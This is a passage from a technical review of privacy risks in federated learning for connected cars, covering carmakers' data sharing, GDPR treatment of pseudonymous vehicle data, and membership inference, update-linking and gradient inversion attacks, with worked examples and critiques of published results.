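There is good evidence that carmakers collect and share drivers' data. *What Are Cars Collecting?*, by Moore, Yamagishi and colleagues, reviewed the American privacy policies of 17 large manufacturers and found that the companies may collect locations, biometric identifiers and sound from the cabin. Most share user data with third parties. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Your driving data for the price of a gumball*, General Motors told a US senator's staff that it had shared location data on all drivers who activated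 their car's internet connection, including those who had not joined its programme for monitoring driving habits.

*Automatic Transmission* (2026), a study by Northeastern University and the nonprofit Consumer Reports, traced where cars' data went. *Study of Data Privacy in the Connected Cars Shows OEM Apps Sharing* (Walford, 2026) describes the method. The researchers parked cars inside a tent that blocks radio signals and connected them to a Wi-Fi access point that logged their outgoing traffic. They also collected data during normal driving and during hard acceleration, braking and swerving. They tested 21 cars from model years 2022 to 2025 and 30 companion phone apps, and accepted every consent request.

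James (2026), in *Study finds many new cars share your data with third-party companies*, reports that 19 of the 21 cars contacted at least one third party. According to Smalley (2026), in *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says*, 28 of the 30 apps sent data to an advertising or analytics firm, and seven sent at least one item that could identify a person, such as a name, an email address or a precise location. Four General Motors apps and the Honda, Nissan and Lincoln apps sent the vehicle identification number, the manufacturer's unique number for each car, with a location or an email address.

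Laskov (2026) notes in *A car hacker's gold mine for connected cars* that most of the traffic was encrypted, so the study is better evidence of where data go than of what they contain. The researchers also accepted every consent request, which probably overestimates how much data cautious owners' cars send, though Smalley reports that some manufacturers warn customers their car may not work if they opt out.

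The objection holds when a manufacturer trains a model on its own fleet and runs the server, the credentials and the internet connection. The company can use its other records to match a pseudonym to a car, so the car's owner has to rely on law, contracts and the company's internal rules for privacy. Most of the real projects described earlier are close to this case.

This argument is much weaker when the task publisher isn't the car's manufacturer. A road authority, a map company or a rival manufacturer doesn't normally know which car is which, and a shared reputation record would give it a way to find out. Roadside eavesdroppers and readers of a public ledger don't have the manufacturer's information either. Privacy also involves more than location, because an update may reveal something about images that the manufacturer has never collected.

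The apps' behaviour is a reason to be more careful with reputation records. If advertising firms already hold vehicle identification numbers with email addresses, a public ledger that used the same numbers would let those firms link each entry to a person. A random identifier that appears nowhere else would prevent that simple match.

What manufacturers know and share can also change, but data on a ledger that nobody can alter cannot be deleted or corrected. Walford notes that the Mercedes-Benz EQS, Range Rover and Buick Envista sent nothing to advertising or tracking firms, although they contacted other outside domains. Smalley reports that Honda, after hearing of the findings, told a data analytics vendor to delete the location data it had received. Smalley also notes that Californian authorities fined General Motors over $12 million in May 2026 and barred it for five years from passing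 drivers' data to data brokers or credit reporting agencies.

### Pseudonymous vehicle data in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person. Replacing a name with a pseudonym doesn't by itself take data outside the law. Recital 26 treats pseudonymised data as personal if someone could link them to a person using additional information, considering the means people are reasonably likely to use.

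Under two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel v Scania* (2023), the court held that a vehicle identification number isn't personal data in itself, but becomes personal data for anyone who reasonably has the means to associate it with a person. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), it held that pseudonymised data aren't necessarily personal data for every recipient. A company that can't reasonably identify the people may fall outside the rules, but the organisation that holds the key remains bound by them. That organisation must also tell people which recipients will get their data, even if those recipients couldn't identify them.

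For federated learning, the same update can therefore have a different legal status depending on who holds it:

- **The manufacturer** can usually connect a car to a customer, so its records are personal data.
- **The certification authorities** keep the information needed to trace pseudonyms, so their records are personal data too.
- **A task publisher that pays owners directly** knows who they are from the payments.
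- **An independent publisher that sees only a short-lived pseudonym**, and pays through someone else, can argue that it holds no personal data. The argument weakens as it links more tasks to the same car, because the history itself becomes a means of identifying the owner.

European data protection authorities interpret personal data broadly. In a 2017 opinion on cooperative transport systems, their joint working party concluded that the messages cars broadcast are personal data, even though the cars sign them under pseudonyms. In 2021 its successor, the European Data Protection Board, adopted guidelines on connected vehicles that treat much of a car's data as personal, including technical data without a name attached. The guidelines recommend processing data inside the vehicle where possible, which favours federated learning over uploading images, but they don't exempt the model updates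 or the reputation record.

A permanent ledger is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's rights to correction and erasure. The European Data Protection Board's 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains advise against storing personal data on a chain where this conflicts with data protection principles. A reputation scheme could keep opinions about vehicles in a database that allows deletion and put only a cryptographic fingerprint of them on the ledger. The fingerprint may still count as personal data as long as someone can link it to the original opinions.

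In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information isn't personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation can. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the change in February 2026. It would strengthen the position of independent publishers that see only pseudonyms, but would make little difference to manufacturers, which know their customers, or to publishers that build up a long record of each car.

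## Membership inference and tracing an update to a vehicle

Changing pseudonyms makes a car harder to follow by radio, but a training server also receives the car's updates, which depend on its data. An honest-but-curious server can use the updates to guess whether a particular record was in the training data, which car held it and which car sent a given update.

### Was a particular trip in the training data?

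Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls it one of the key threats to participants' privacy. It works because a model usually fits its training records better than new ones.

A road-condition model might give the correct label 99% confidence on one of its training images and 80% on a similar new image. The usual measure of error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that confidence, which is 0.01 for the training image and 0.22 for the new one. The simplest attack treats every record with a loss below some threshold, say 0.1, as a member of the training set. It makes many mistakes, because a clear photograph of a dry motorway is easy to label even if the model has never seen it.

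The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for how easy each record is to predict. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) describes how the attacker trains many models of the same kind, some with the record and some without it, and turns each model's confidence $p$ into a score, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Suppose the models trained with the record score 3 on average, those trained without it score 1, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model is 95% confident, its score is 2.94, which is about 6.6 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not.

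For a car, a record may be a complete trip or an image of a place. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) notes that a car's data can reflect its location, route and driver's habits. *Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives the example of a model trained on the trips of someone who often visits a cancer hospital, where recognising those trips as training data could reveal the person's illness.

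A membership inference attacker must already have the record, or something close to it. An attacker with a picture of a clinic's car park learns little from finding that one of 10,000 cars trained on it, but the finding becomes sensitive if the attacker can connect it to a particular car.

### Why it matters which car sent the update

A positive result is only as good as the attacker's odds before the test. If the attack recognises a share TPR of the true members and wrongly flags a share FPR of the other records, and the attacker starts with a probability $p$ that the record is a member, a positive result is correct with probability

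$$\frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose an attack recognises 5% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

| Probability before the test | Probability after a positive result |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

Researchers often test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, which corresponds to the top row. The bottom row corresponds to a server trying to find which of 1,000 cars took a picture outside a clinic. If the server tests all 1,000 updates, it will flag about one wrong car on average and have a 5% chance of flagging the right one.

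Information about identity gives the attacker a higher starting probability in the table. If connection logs show that only ten of the cars were in that part of the city, and the server can tell which updates came from those ten, the starting probability is 1 in 10 and a positive result is 85% certain, even though the attack itself hasn't improved. A lasting identity is dangerous partly because it lets the server combine the update with everything else it knows about the car.

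### Finding the car that holds a record

Source inference starts with a record that the attacker already believes was in the training data and asks which participant held it. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simple method in which the server measures the loss of each participant's model on the record and picks the participant with the smallest loss. If three cars return models with losses of 0.9, 0.2 and 1.1 on a picture of a flooded underpass, the server picks the second car.

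They justify the rule with Bayes' theorem. Leaving out an average over what the server doesn't know about the other records, the probability that participant $k$ held the record is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_{\text{others}} - \ell_k}{\gamma} + \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a score into a probability, $\ell_k$ is the loss of the participant's model and $\ell_{\text{others}}$ is the typical loss of models not trained on the record. $\gamma$ reflects the randomness of training, and $\lambda$ is the starting probability, 0.1 with ten participants. If the two losses are equal, the probability stays at 0.1 and the server has learned nothing. If the participant's loss is 0.5, the typical loss is 2 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the probability rises to 0.69.

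Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Source Inference Attacks*, tested the method more fully, with ten participants and 100 target records from each. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The best result was 67.1%, on Purchase, a set of shopping records. The table gives success rates in percent when participants send full models, for three datasets, two ways of dividing the data, and one or ten passes through the data before each upload:

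| Dataset | Similar data, 1 pass | Similar data, 10 passes | Very different data, 1 pass | Very different data, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 15.6 | 28.2 | 67.1 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.6 | 51.1 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| MNIST | 12.1 | 13.5 | 58.4 | 42.3 |

The attack works better when each participant's model overfits, meaning that it performs much better on its training data than on new data. A participant with unusual data overfits more because its records don't represent everyone else's. Extra passes over the training data usually increase overfitting too. On MNIST, however, they reduced the attack's success when participants' data differed greatly, perhaps because the models also became better at labelling other participants' digits. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, also conclude that differences between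 participants' data increase the risk of membership inference.

Both conditions are common in vehicle fleets, because cars collect different data and usually take many training steps between uploads.

The 67.1% may overstate how well the server recognises individual records, because when participants hold very different data, the server can succeed by working out who has a category. If only one car has pictures of ice, its model will have the smallest loss on any picture of ice, including pictures it wasn't trained on. The server can still tell from this where the car has been. The 51.1% on CIFAR-10 is stronger evidence that a model memorises particular records, because all ten participants had nearly the same mix of categories.

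The figures are also the highest rates over 20 rounds, and a real attacker wouldn't know which round was best. Hu and colleagues expect lower success with thousands of participants, though still better than guessing as long as the models behave differently on their own data.

The risk remains when participants send their models' outputs on shared images instead of the parameters, as in the yawning-driver design described earlier. In that setting, Hu and colleagues had the server train a copy of each participant's model from that model's outputs. The attack succeeded up to 46.7% of the time on handwritten characters and 45.6% on photographs.

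Differential privacy reduced the attack's success rate but made the models far less accurate. On Purchase, the success rate fell from 34.8% to 24.8%, while the model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 32.1%. On MNIST, both the attack and the model did little better than guessing. Hu and colleagues had only ten participants, and a model trained by a much larger fleet would lose less accuracy because the noise from many cars partly cancels in the average.

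### Recognising a car by its updates

In client identity inference, the server tries to tell which participant sent an update, and it needs no target record. Akarma, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, studied this attack with vehicles in mind but used phone data as a stand-in. Their dataset has 10,299 measurements from the motion sensors of phones carried by 30 people during six everyday activities. A car's motion sensors record the same kinds of signal, acceleration and rotation.

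They divided the data among ten simulated participants, giving each a different mix of activities, and ran 20 rounds of training. The attack had three stages:

1. In rounds 1 to 8, the server stored every update with the sender's identity, which gave it 80 labelled examples.
2. It scaled every update to the same length, compressed it to 50 numbers and trained classifiers to predict the sender.
3. From round 9 on, it used the classifiers to identify the senders of new updates.

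Three classifiers (logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network) each identified the sender almost every time. Guessing would have been right 10% of the time. A car that changed its pseudonym after taking part in eight rounds would therefore gain almost no privacy from this server.

The result is clear for this setting, but it is weak evidence of how easily a server could recognise one car among thousands. Akarma and colleagues also divided the measurements by activity, so the participants weren't individual people. The classifiers may have recognised each participant's mix of activities rather than anyone's way of moving. The equivalent for a car would be its mix of motorways, city streets and night driving, which is still quite distinctive. When the data was divided evenly, the attack beat guessing in the early rounds, but it is unclear by how much.

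Akarma and colleagues acknowledge that phone data lack features of driving such as speed changes and road vibration, and that real vehicle data could be easier or harder to tell apart.

### Do clipping and noise hide the sender?

Akarma and colleagues also tested a defence in which each participant clips its update to a maximum length of 1 and then adds random noise. They recommend a noise level, $\sigma$, between 0.1 and 0.2. The table sets their results beside the epsilon that follows from their own formula:

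| Noise level | Model accuracy | Senders identified | Epsilon by the formula | Epsilon as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clipping only) | 94.4% | 12.7% | No limit | Not given |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 14.8% | 1,215 | 296 |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 16.4% | 357 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 66.5% | 15.8% | 83 | 12.1 |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 14.8% | 31 | 31.4 |

Clipping alone cut the attack from nearly 100% to 12.7% without reducing the model's accuracy. Akarma and colleagues attribute this to clipping removing differences in the length of updates. But their attacker already removes those differences by scaling every update to the same length. For example, clipping an update of (3, 4), which has length 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), and so does scaling it to length 1, so the classifier should receive the same input in both cases.

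Clipping could still indirectly affect what participants send in later rounds by changing how the shared model develops. But it's hard to see why that would hide the senders almost completely while leaving the model just as accurate.

In an earlier experiment, however, Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko (2023, *Fingerprint Attack*) clipped updates at three limits without adding noise, and their attack still grouped the updates of 20 participants by sender without error. Those limits may have been too loose to have much effect. Even so, the 12.7% result is not enough reason to rely on clipping alone to hide a car's identity until someone has repeated and explained it.

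Adding noise after clipping didn't reduce the attack's success rate any further. The rates with noise, 14.8% to 16.4%, are slightly higher than without it, though the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Clipping had already removed nearly all of the attack's success, so the experiment gives no evidence that noise at the recommended level hides the sender.

**Epsilon.** The formula comes from a standard method for adding up the privacy loss over $T$ rounds. It contains a free parameter, and choosing the best value for it gives

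$$\varepsilon = A + 2\sqrt{A \ln(1/\delta)}, \qquad A = \frac{T}{2\sigma^2}$$

Here $T$ is 20 and $\delta$, a small allowance for the guarantee to fail, is 1 in 100,000. At a noise level of 1, $A$ is 10 and epsilon is 10 + 2 × √(10 × 11.5), or about 31, which matches the printed value. The other three printed values are between about a seventh and a quarter of what the formula gives. The four printed values can't all be right, because epsilon rises from 12.1 to 31.4 when the noise doubles, and more noise can only lower epsilon.

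Even the corrected figures are optimistic if the aim is to hide which car sent an update. The formula assumes that one participant can change the result by at most the clipping length, but two clipped updates in opposite directions can differ by twice that length. Allowing for this multiplies $A$ by four, which raises epsilon to 83 at a noise level of 1.

Akarma and colleagues concede that the recommended noise gives only a loose formal guarantee. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes the top-scoring entry in the membership-inference track of a genomic-data contest run by NIST, the American standards agency. For comparison, that contest's low-privacy tier had an epsilon of 200. Epsilon can measure protection for one record or for a whole participant, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but epsilons of 357 and 1,215 are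 not meaningful limits under either definition.

Epsilon limits how well the best possible attacker can do, and an ordinary attacker may be much less successful. At a noise level of 0.1, an attacker who knew the exact updates that two cars would send could almost always tell them apart, because the updates may be up to 2 apart and the noise along the line between them is typically about 0.1. The attacker in the experiment had to learn what each participant's updates look like from eight noisy examples of a model with nearly 180,000 parameters.

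Akarma and colleagues also divided participants into groups of two, three or five, each training its own model, as cars near the same roadside unit might. The server identified the sender within a group 50%, 33% and 20% of the time, no better than guessing. This is surprising because the same server could tell all ten participants apart when they had no defense, and the proof that it can only guess assumes that updates within a group are indistinguishable. A group of two also hides a car less well than a group of ten, and a group based on a roadside unit reveals roughly where the car is.

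### Linking updates without knowing any names

The attack by Akarma and colleagues needs labelled examples, but a server can link updates without them. Xu and colleagues assumed that a trusted intermediary, called a shuffler, removes the senders' names and shuffles the updates. Their server compares each update from one round with each from the next and pairs them to maximize their total similarity. Repeating this each round produces a chain of updates for each participant. The server only has to store two rounds at a time.

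In tests on language models, the attack was 100% accurate over ten rounds with 20 participants who each held newsgroup messages on a single topic. With 70 participants who each held one person's side of everyday conversations, it was about 50% accurate, against 15% for random grouping. Cars that always drive on one type of road resemble the newsgroup participants, while cars with ordinary mixed journeys are probably closer to the conversation participants.

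The one-to-one pairing assumes that the same participants take part in every round, but cars often don't. Xu and colleagues expect their other method, which sorts all the updates into clusters, to be less affected by this. The attack also weakened when the shared model changed faster between rounds. On the newsgroups data, a server learning rate 100 times higher cut the attack's accuracy from 100% to 53%.

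In these experiments, noise at an epsilon of about 2.2 left the newsgroup attack barely better than random grouping. But the model took about three times as many rounds to train, and each round took about four times as long.

*IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) studies systems in which each participant chooses its own epsilon and the server gives less weight to noisier updates. The server therefore has to know how much noise each update contains, and if it is the attacker, it can use that information to train a program that removes some of the noise.

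In their simulations, 20 of 200 participants took part in each of 50 rounds. Direct comparison of the noisy updates correctly linked only 18% of them to another update from the same participant. After the program removed some of the noise, this rose to 76%. Most of their data recorded households' electricity use, and the server could also distinguish households active by day from those active at night. It could presumably also distinguish commuters from night-shift drivers.

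Owners who accepted less noise were the most exposed. The server inferred this kind of information correctly 81% of the time for participants with an epsilon above 4, and 41% of the time for those at 1 or below. Some payment schemes described earlier pay owners to accept a larger epsilon, so those owners sell more privacy than one would expect from the price of a single update. An unusual epsilon can itself help identify a car.

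Removing the senders' names reduced these rates only to 72% and 38%. Riya and colleagues therefore propose a shuffler that swaps individual parameters between participants with similar epsilons. If A sends (1, 2) and B sends (3, 4), the server might receive (3, 2) and (1, 4). The total is still (4, 6), so the average doesn't change, but neither update comes from a single car. Shuffling reduced linking to about the level of guessing.

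The swap requires a shuffler that doesn't share information with the server, and enough cars with similar epsilons in each round. If every car chooses a different epsilon, Riya and colleagues merge neighbouring groups, which mixes updates with different amounts of noise and can make the model less accurate. The server also loses the individual updates it would need to score each car.

Pseudonyms therefore don't hide a car whose updates are recognisable. A server that recognises the updates can link them without tracking the car on the road, and if the car has ever connected under its real identity, the server can attach that identity to all the linked updates.

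### Pooling evidence over many rounds

Linked updates also make a weak membership test more useful. Suppose a test gives a positive result for 60% of members and 40% of non-members. One positive result makes membership 1.5 times likelier relative to non-membership, and one negative result makes it 1.5 times less likely. If a record is a member, 20 rounds will produce about 12 positive results and eight negative ones. The four extra positives multiply the odds by $1.5^4$, or about 5:

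| Rounds from the same car | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (positive) | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 3,300 | 77% |
| 200 | 11 million | Over 99.9% |

This calculation assumes that the test's mistakes are independent from round to round. The real gain is smaller because they aren't: an easy picture that resembles a training record in one round will probably resemble one in the next. The calculation also assumes that the server knows which 100 updates came from the same car. Mixing in updates from other cars weakens the evidence.

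*United We Defend* (2026) describes attacks on federated learning that track how a record's loss, or the size of its gradient, changes during training. These perform better than attacks that examine individual updates. One of them, FedMIA, adapts LiRA to combine signals from several rounds.

*Res-MIA* (2026) presents an attack that doesn't require the attacker to train any models. It also discusses earlier work on people whose data several organisations hold. In that work, combining signals across training rounds revealed whether a person's data were in the training set, even with some defences in place. A driver who uses a family car, a company car and a hire car could be in a similar position.

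Pooling can even get around secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that works because a different group takes part in each round. Suppose a simple linear test gives 1 for a car that holds a certain record and 0 for any other car. The test gives 1 on the sum for A and B, 1 for A and C, and 0 for B and C, so A must be the car with the record. Real measurements are noisy, so the server needs many rounds and picks the answer that fits them best.

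The server can only work out individual updates from the sums if it knows which cars took part in each round. If every car joined each round under a fresh pseudonym, the server couldn't tell that the same car had contributed to two sums, and it would have no individual updates to compare. Secure aggregation and changing pseudonyms therefore protect a car better together than either does alone. A lasting reputation identity shown in every round would remove that advantage.

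### How strong the attacks are in practice

Researchers may well overstate the risk of membership inference. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) examined 13 well-known attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 16 of the 61 were reliable, meaning that at least 95% of positive results would be correct if one record in ten were in the training data. In 27 of the 37 combinations where overfitting could be measured, the model was more than ten percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data. Eight of the attacks also required a lot of computation, mostly because the attacker had to train several extra models.

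The dataset closest to driving data contains locations visited by users of the app Foursquare. An early attack on it recognised 98% of members but also flagged about 47% of non-members. If one record in ten were a member, only 19% of its positive results would be correct. The model under attack was an easy target because it was 100% accurate on its training data but only 67% accurate on new data. A later attack recognised 4.9% of members and flagged 0.1% of non-members, rates similar to those in the worked example above. With the same one in ten records being members, about 84% of its positive results would be correct.

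Jebreel and Sánchez reached a similar conclusion about LiRA. They gave the attacker 256 extra models but had the model's owner take ordinary precautions against overfitting, such as varying the training images or starting from a model already trained on other data. The attacker also had to set its threshold without access to the target's training data. When at most one in ten records came from that training data, the share of flagged records that were correctly identified often fell from nearly 100% to much less. The flagged records also changed from one training run to the next, so a single run is weak evidence about a particular trip.

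Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer conclude that defences such as differential privacy often reduce accuracy more than the threat justifies. That is reasonable for a finished model that outsiders can only query, which is the situation both studies examine. It is less convincing for federated learning, where the server sees each car's model before averaging. A model trained on one car's images overfits more easily than one trained by a whole fleet, and the server may know enough about the car to start with better odds than one in ten.

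Neither study covers linking an update to its sender, where the evidence of risk is stronger. The linking attacks were highly accurate without a target record, but the experiments used text, household electricity data, photographs and phone measurements, with three to 200 participants. None of these studies tested the attacks on updates from real cars.

The LiRA study also suggests a way for a car to check its own risk with little computation. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the attack's success is closely related to the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. A car could set aside some images before training and compare the two losses before it uploads anything. If the loss is 0.30 on the held-out images and 0.10 on the training images, the ratio is 3, and the car could train for fewer passes or skip the round. A low ratio would make membership inference harder,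 but it wouldn't stop a server from recognising the car by its usual mix of roads.

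## Model inversion and reconstruction of driving data from updates

Membership inference tests whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Reconstruction attacks try to produce the record itself, such as a camera frame or a position. Model inversion does this from a trained model's outputs or parameters, while gradient inversion uses one vehicle's update. After a single training step, the update is the gradient (the slope of the error for each parameter) multiplied by the step size.

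Writing on vehicles often treats model inversion and the reconstruction of data from updates as the same attack. *SecureDrive-FL* (Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues, 2026), a design for driver-monitoring models, lists model inversion among the ways to reconstruct data from updates, but the attack it cites uses a model's confidence scores.

### Who can mount each attack

| | Model inversion | Gradient inversion |
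|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A trained model's outputs or parameters | One vehicle's update |
| Who can try it | Anyone who can query the model, including every car that receives it | The server, an edge server or roadside unit that handles single updates, or an eavesdropper if the car doesn't encrypt them |
| Typical result | Features common to a category of records | Particular training records |

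In model inversion, the attacker searches for the input that the model most confidently assigns to a category. For a road-condition model trained by a whole fleet, this would give a generic image of an icy road. *GRNN* (Ren, Deng and Xie, 2021) cites earlier work in which a generator produced images resembling the training images for any category the attacker could name. Such attacks are more serious if a category is a person, as in a model that recognises who is driving, or if one car supplied nearly all the images in a category. The server can also attack the model that a single car returns, before averaging, and any features it recovers then come mostly from that car.

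*Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes gradient attacks at the server from those at the client, which reach only that client's data. For cars, the server is the main concern, since an intruder in the car's computer could probably copy the car's images directly.

### How an update gives away its input

Many models contain layers in which each neuron multiplies its inputs $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a number $b$, called the bias. If $\delta$ is the slope of the error with respect to the neuron's result, then

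$$\nabla_w = \delta x, \qquad \nabla_b = \delta, \qquad x = \frac{\nabla_w}{\nabla_b}$$

Anyone who sees both gradients can therefore divide one by the other and get the input back. The step size cancels, so the attacker doesn't need to know it. Suppose a car trains on the record (3, 5), and then on a batch that also contains (1, 1):

| Records | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
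| (3, 5) | (0.6, 1.0) | 0.2 | (3, 5) |
| (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | (1, 1) |
| Both together | (0.8, 1.2) | 0.4 | (2, 3) |

With both records in the batch, the server recovers only their average, or a weighted average if their bias gradients differ. A batch of 32 images gives a blend of 32, and a car that makes a full pass through 600 images before uploading may send a blend of all 600. If the car takes several local steps, the server also never sees the parameters the car uses to calculate each gradient after the first.

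This protection has limits. Many neurons output zero for most inputs, and an image that doesn't activate a neuron adds nothing to its gradients. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, the ratio gives that image exactly, so an attacker could recover an unusual scene even from a large batch.

Blending also hides records only if they differ substantially. The average of (3, 5) and (3.2, 4.8) is (3.1, 4.9), which is close to both. A driver-monitoring camera films the same face and seat in every frame, so a blend of its images could still be recognisable.

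However, the ratio gives the input of one layer, which is the original image only if that layer comes first. Most vision models begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to calculate training samples directly from the gradients of these layers too.

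Labels leak more easily than images. In an ordinary classifier, the bias gradient of each output is the model's probability for that category, minus 1 if the category is correct. If a model is shown an icy road and assigns probabilities of 0.7 to dry, 0.2 to wet and 0.1 to ice, the gradients are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. Only the gradient for ice is negative, so the server can infer that the car met an icy road even if it can't reconstruct the picture.

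### Searching for an image that fits the update

When division doesn't work, the attacker can search instead. The method dates from 2019 and works as follows:

1. The attacker works out the label from the output layer and starts with an image of random noise.
2. It calculates the gradient $g(x)$ that this image would produce with the shared model.
3. It changes the image slightly to bring $g(x)$ closer to the gradient $g^*$ that the car sent.
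4. It repeats this thousands of times.

In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; d\bigl(g(x),\, g^*\bigr) + \lambda R(x)$$

where $d$ measures the mismatch and $R$ penalises images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too much.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* and tested one of these attacks with 24,000 search steps per reconstruction. They measured reconstruction quality partly by peak signal-to-noise ratio. At 20 decibels, the typical pixel is wrong by about 10% of the full brightness range, and at 14 decibels by about 20%.

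The attack reached 22 decibels on a batch of four small photographs with different labels, but only 14 when all four had the same label, because their gradients were too similar for the search to separate. A commuter whose images all show dry motorway would be a harder target for the same reason.

Larger batches, higher resolution, more complicated networks and better-trained models also weakened the attack. Recovering a single image from the 50-layer ResNet-50 was harder than recovering a batch of 64 from the 18-layer version. Guo and colleagues also prove that the limit on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of the product of batch size and pixel count. Going from 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224 multiplies that part of the limit by seven. The proof assumes that the mismatch has a single smooth minimum, which isn't guaranteed in real networks.

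Local training makes the search even harder. *AGIC* (2022) describes an attack that simulates all the participant's local steps each time it adjusts its guess. When Guo and colleagues let the server do this with full knowledge of the training settings, its reconstructions of small photographs reached 11.5 to 15.2 decibels, compared with 10.5 to 11.6 when it treated the update as a single gradient. The fully informed attack did better against batches of 16 than against batches of one, probably because smaller batches mean more steps for the same amount of data.

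### Generators and dishonest servers

Some attackers use a generator, a network that produces realistic images, to narrow the search. Ren and colleagues reported recovering images of 256 × 256 pixels from batches of 256. Guo and colleagues found serious weaknesses in three attacks of this general type:

- One searched for the input to a ready-made generator. It produced plausible images even when they replaced the car's gradient with random noise, provided it had the label. The pictures therefore came from the generator's own training, not from the participant's data.
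- One adjusted the generator itself. It recovered real images, but only when the model used the sigmoid activation function, which modern networks rarely do.
- One trained a network to turn gradients into images. This needs a separate dataset resembling the participant's, which Guo and colleagues consider hard to obtain. It is easier for roads, since large driving datasets are public and a carmaker has its own fleet's recordings.

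A malicious server can recover records much more effectively by altering the model it sends out. In the Robbing the Fed attack, the server inserts a layer whose neurons respond to different levels of brightness. Suppose one neuron responds when a record's numbers add up to more than 1 and another when they add up to more than 5. Both records from the earlier example activate the first neuron, but only (3, 5) activates the second. If the bias gradients stay at 0.2 per record, subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves (0.2, 0.2) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (1, 1), so the server has separated the two records.

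With 1,000 of these neurons and batches of 64, Guo and colleagues recovered 60 or 61 of the 64 images exactly, regardless of resolution. A related attack, Fishing, changes only the model's parameters. It makes one image dominate the batch's gradient, and the attacker reconstructs that image by searching.

Guo and colleagues call these attacks impractical because clients can detect the changes with simple checks. Whether this holds for cars depends on who controls their software. A manufacturer could check the models that an outside task publisher sends to its cars, but if the manufacturer is the publisher, the owner has no independent party to check them.

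### Do the attacks work in realistic training?

Guo and colleagues conclude that searching is the most practical attack because it needs no extra resources, but that it gives poor results. They recommend avoiding sigmoid functions, using larger batches and several local steps, and checking each model that arrives from the server.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* for object detection, the task closest to driving. Using COCO, a set of everyday photographs, they attacked three detectors, including YOLOv8-nano, a small relative of the YOLOv8 model in the road-image simulations described earlier. They made the attack easier by using one image per update, one training step and known labels. In normal training mode, the attack recovered nothing recognisable from any of the three detectors.

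To find out why, they moved step by step from random noise towards the true image and compared each step with ten random ones. For YOLOv8-nano in training mode, a random step fitted the update better 97% of the time, so the fit could not guide a search towards the true image.

They attribute this mainly to batch normalisation, in which a layer rescales its values using the average and spread of the current input. The attacker doesn't have the input, so it can't reproduce the rescaling. When the client used fixed averages instead, faint structure from the photograph appeared in the YOLOv8-nano reconstruction. According to *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), earlier demonstrations had simplified the problem by keeping those averages fixed.

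The running averages can leak information, however. A client usually returns 90% of the old average plus 10% of its own. If the server sent 0.50 and gets back 0.52, the client's own average was 10 × 0.52 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.70. Valadi and colleagues used this calculation to strengthen their attack, though it is exact only for a single local step.

Of the modern image classifiers that Valadi and colleagues tested, only Swin-T leaked part of a photograph at full resolution, and adding a second image to the batch stopped the leak. These are fairly strong negative results, but the team tested a single target image in each setting and gave the attacker no generator or other learned knowledge of what images look like. Several of the researchers work for Scaleout and one for AI Sweden, partners in the DREAM project on federated learning in cars, so they have some interest in federated learning being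 safe.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The privacy authority concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the providers didn't extend the project. That model used tables of patient data, and Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their findings for images apply to other kinds of data. The same uncertainty applies to a car's positions and speeds.

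### Camera frames, positions and drivers

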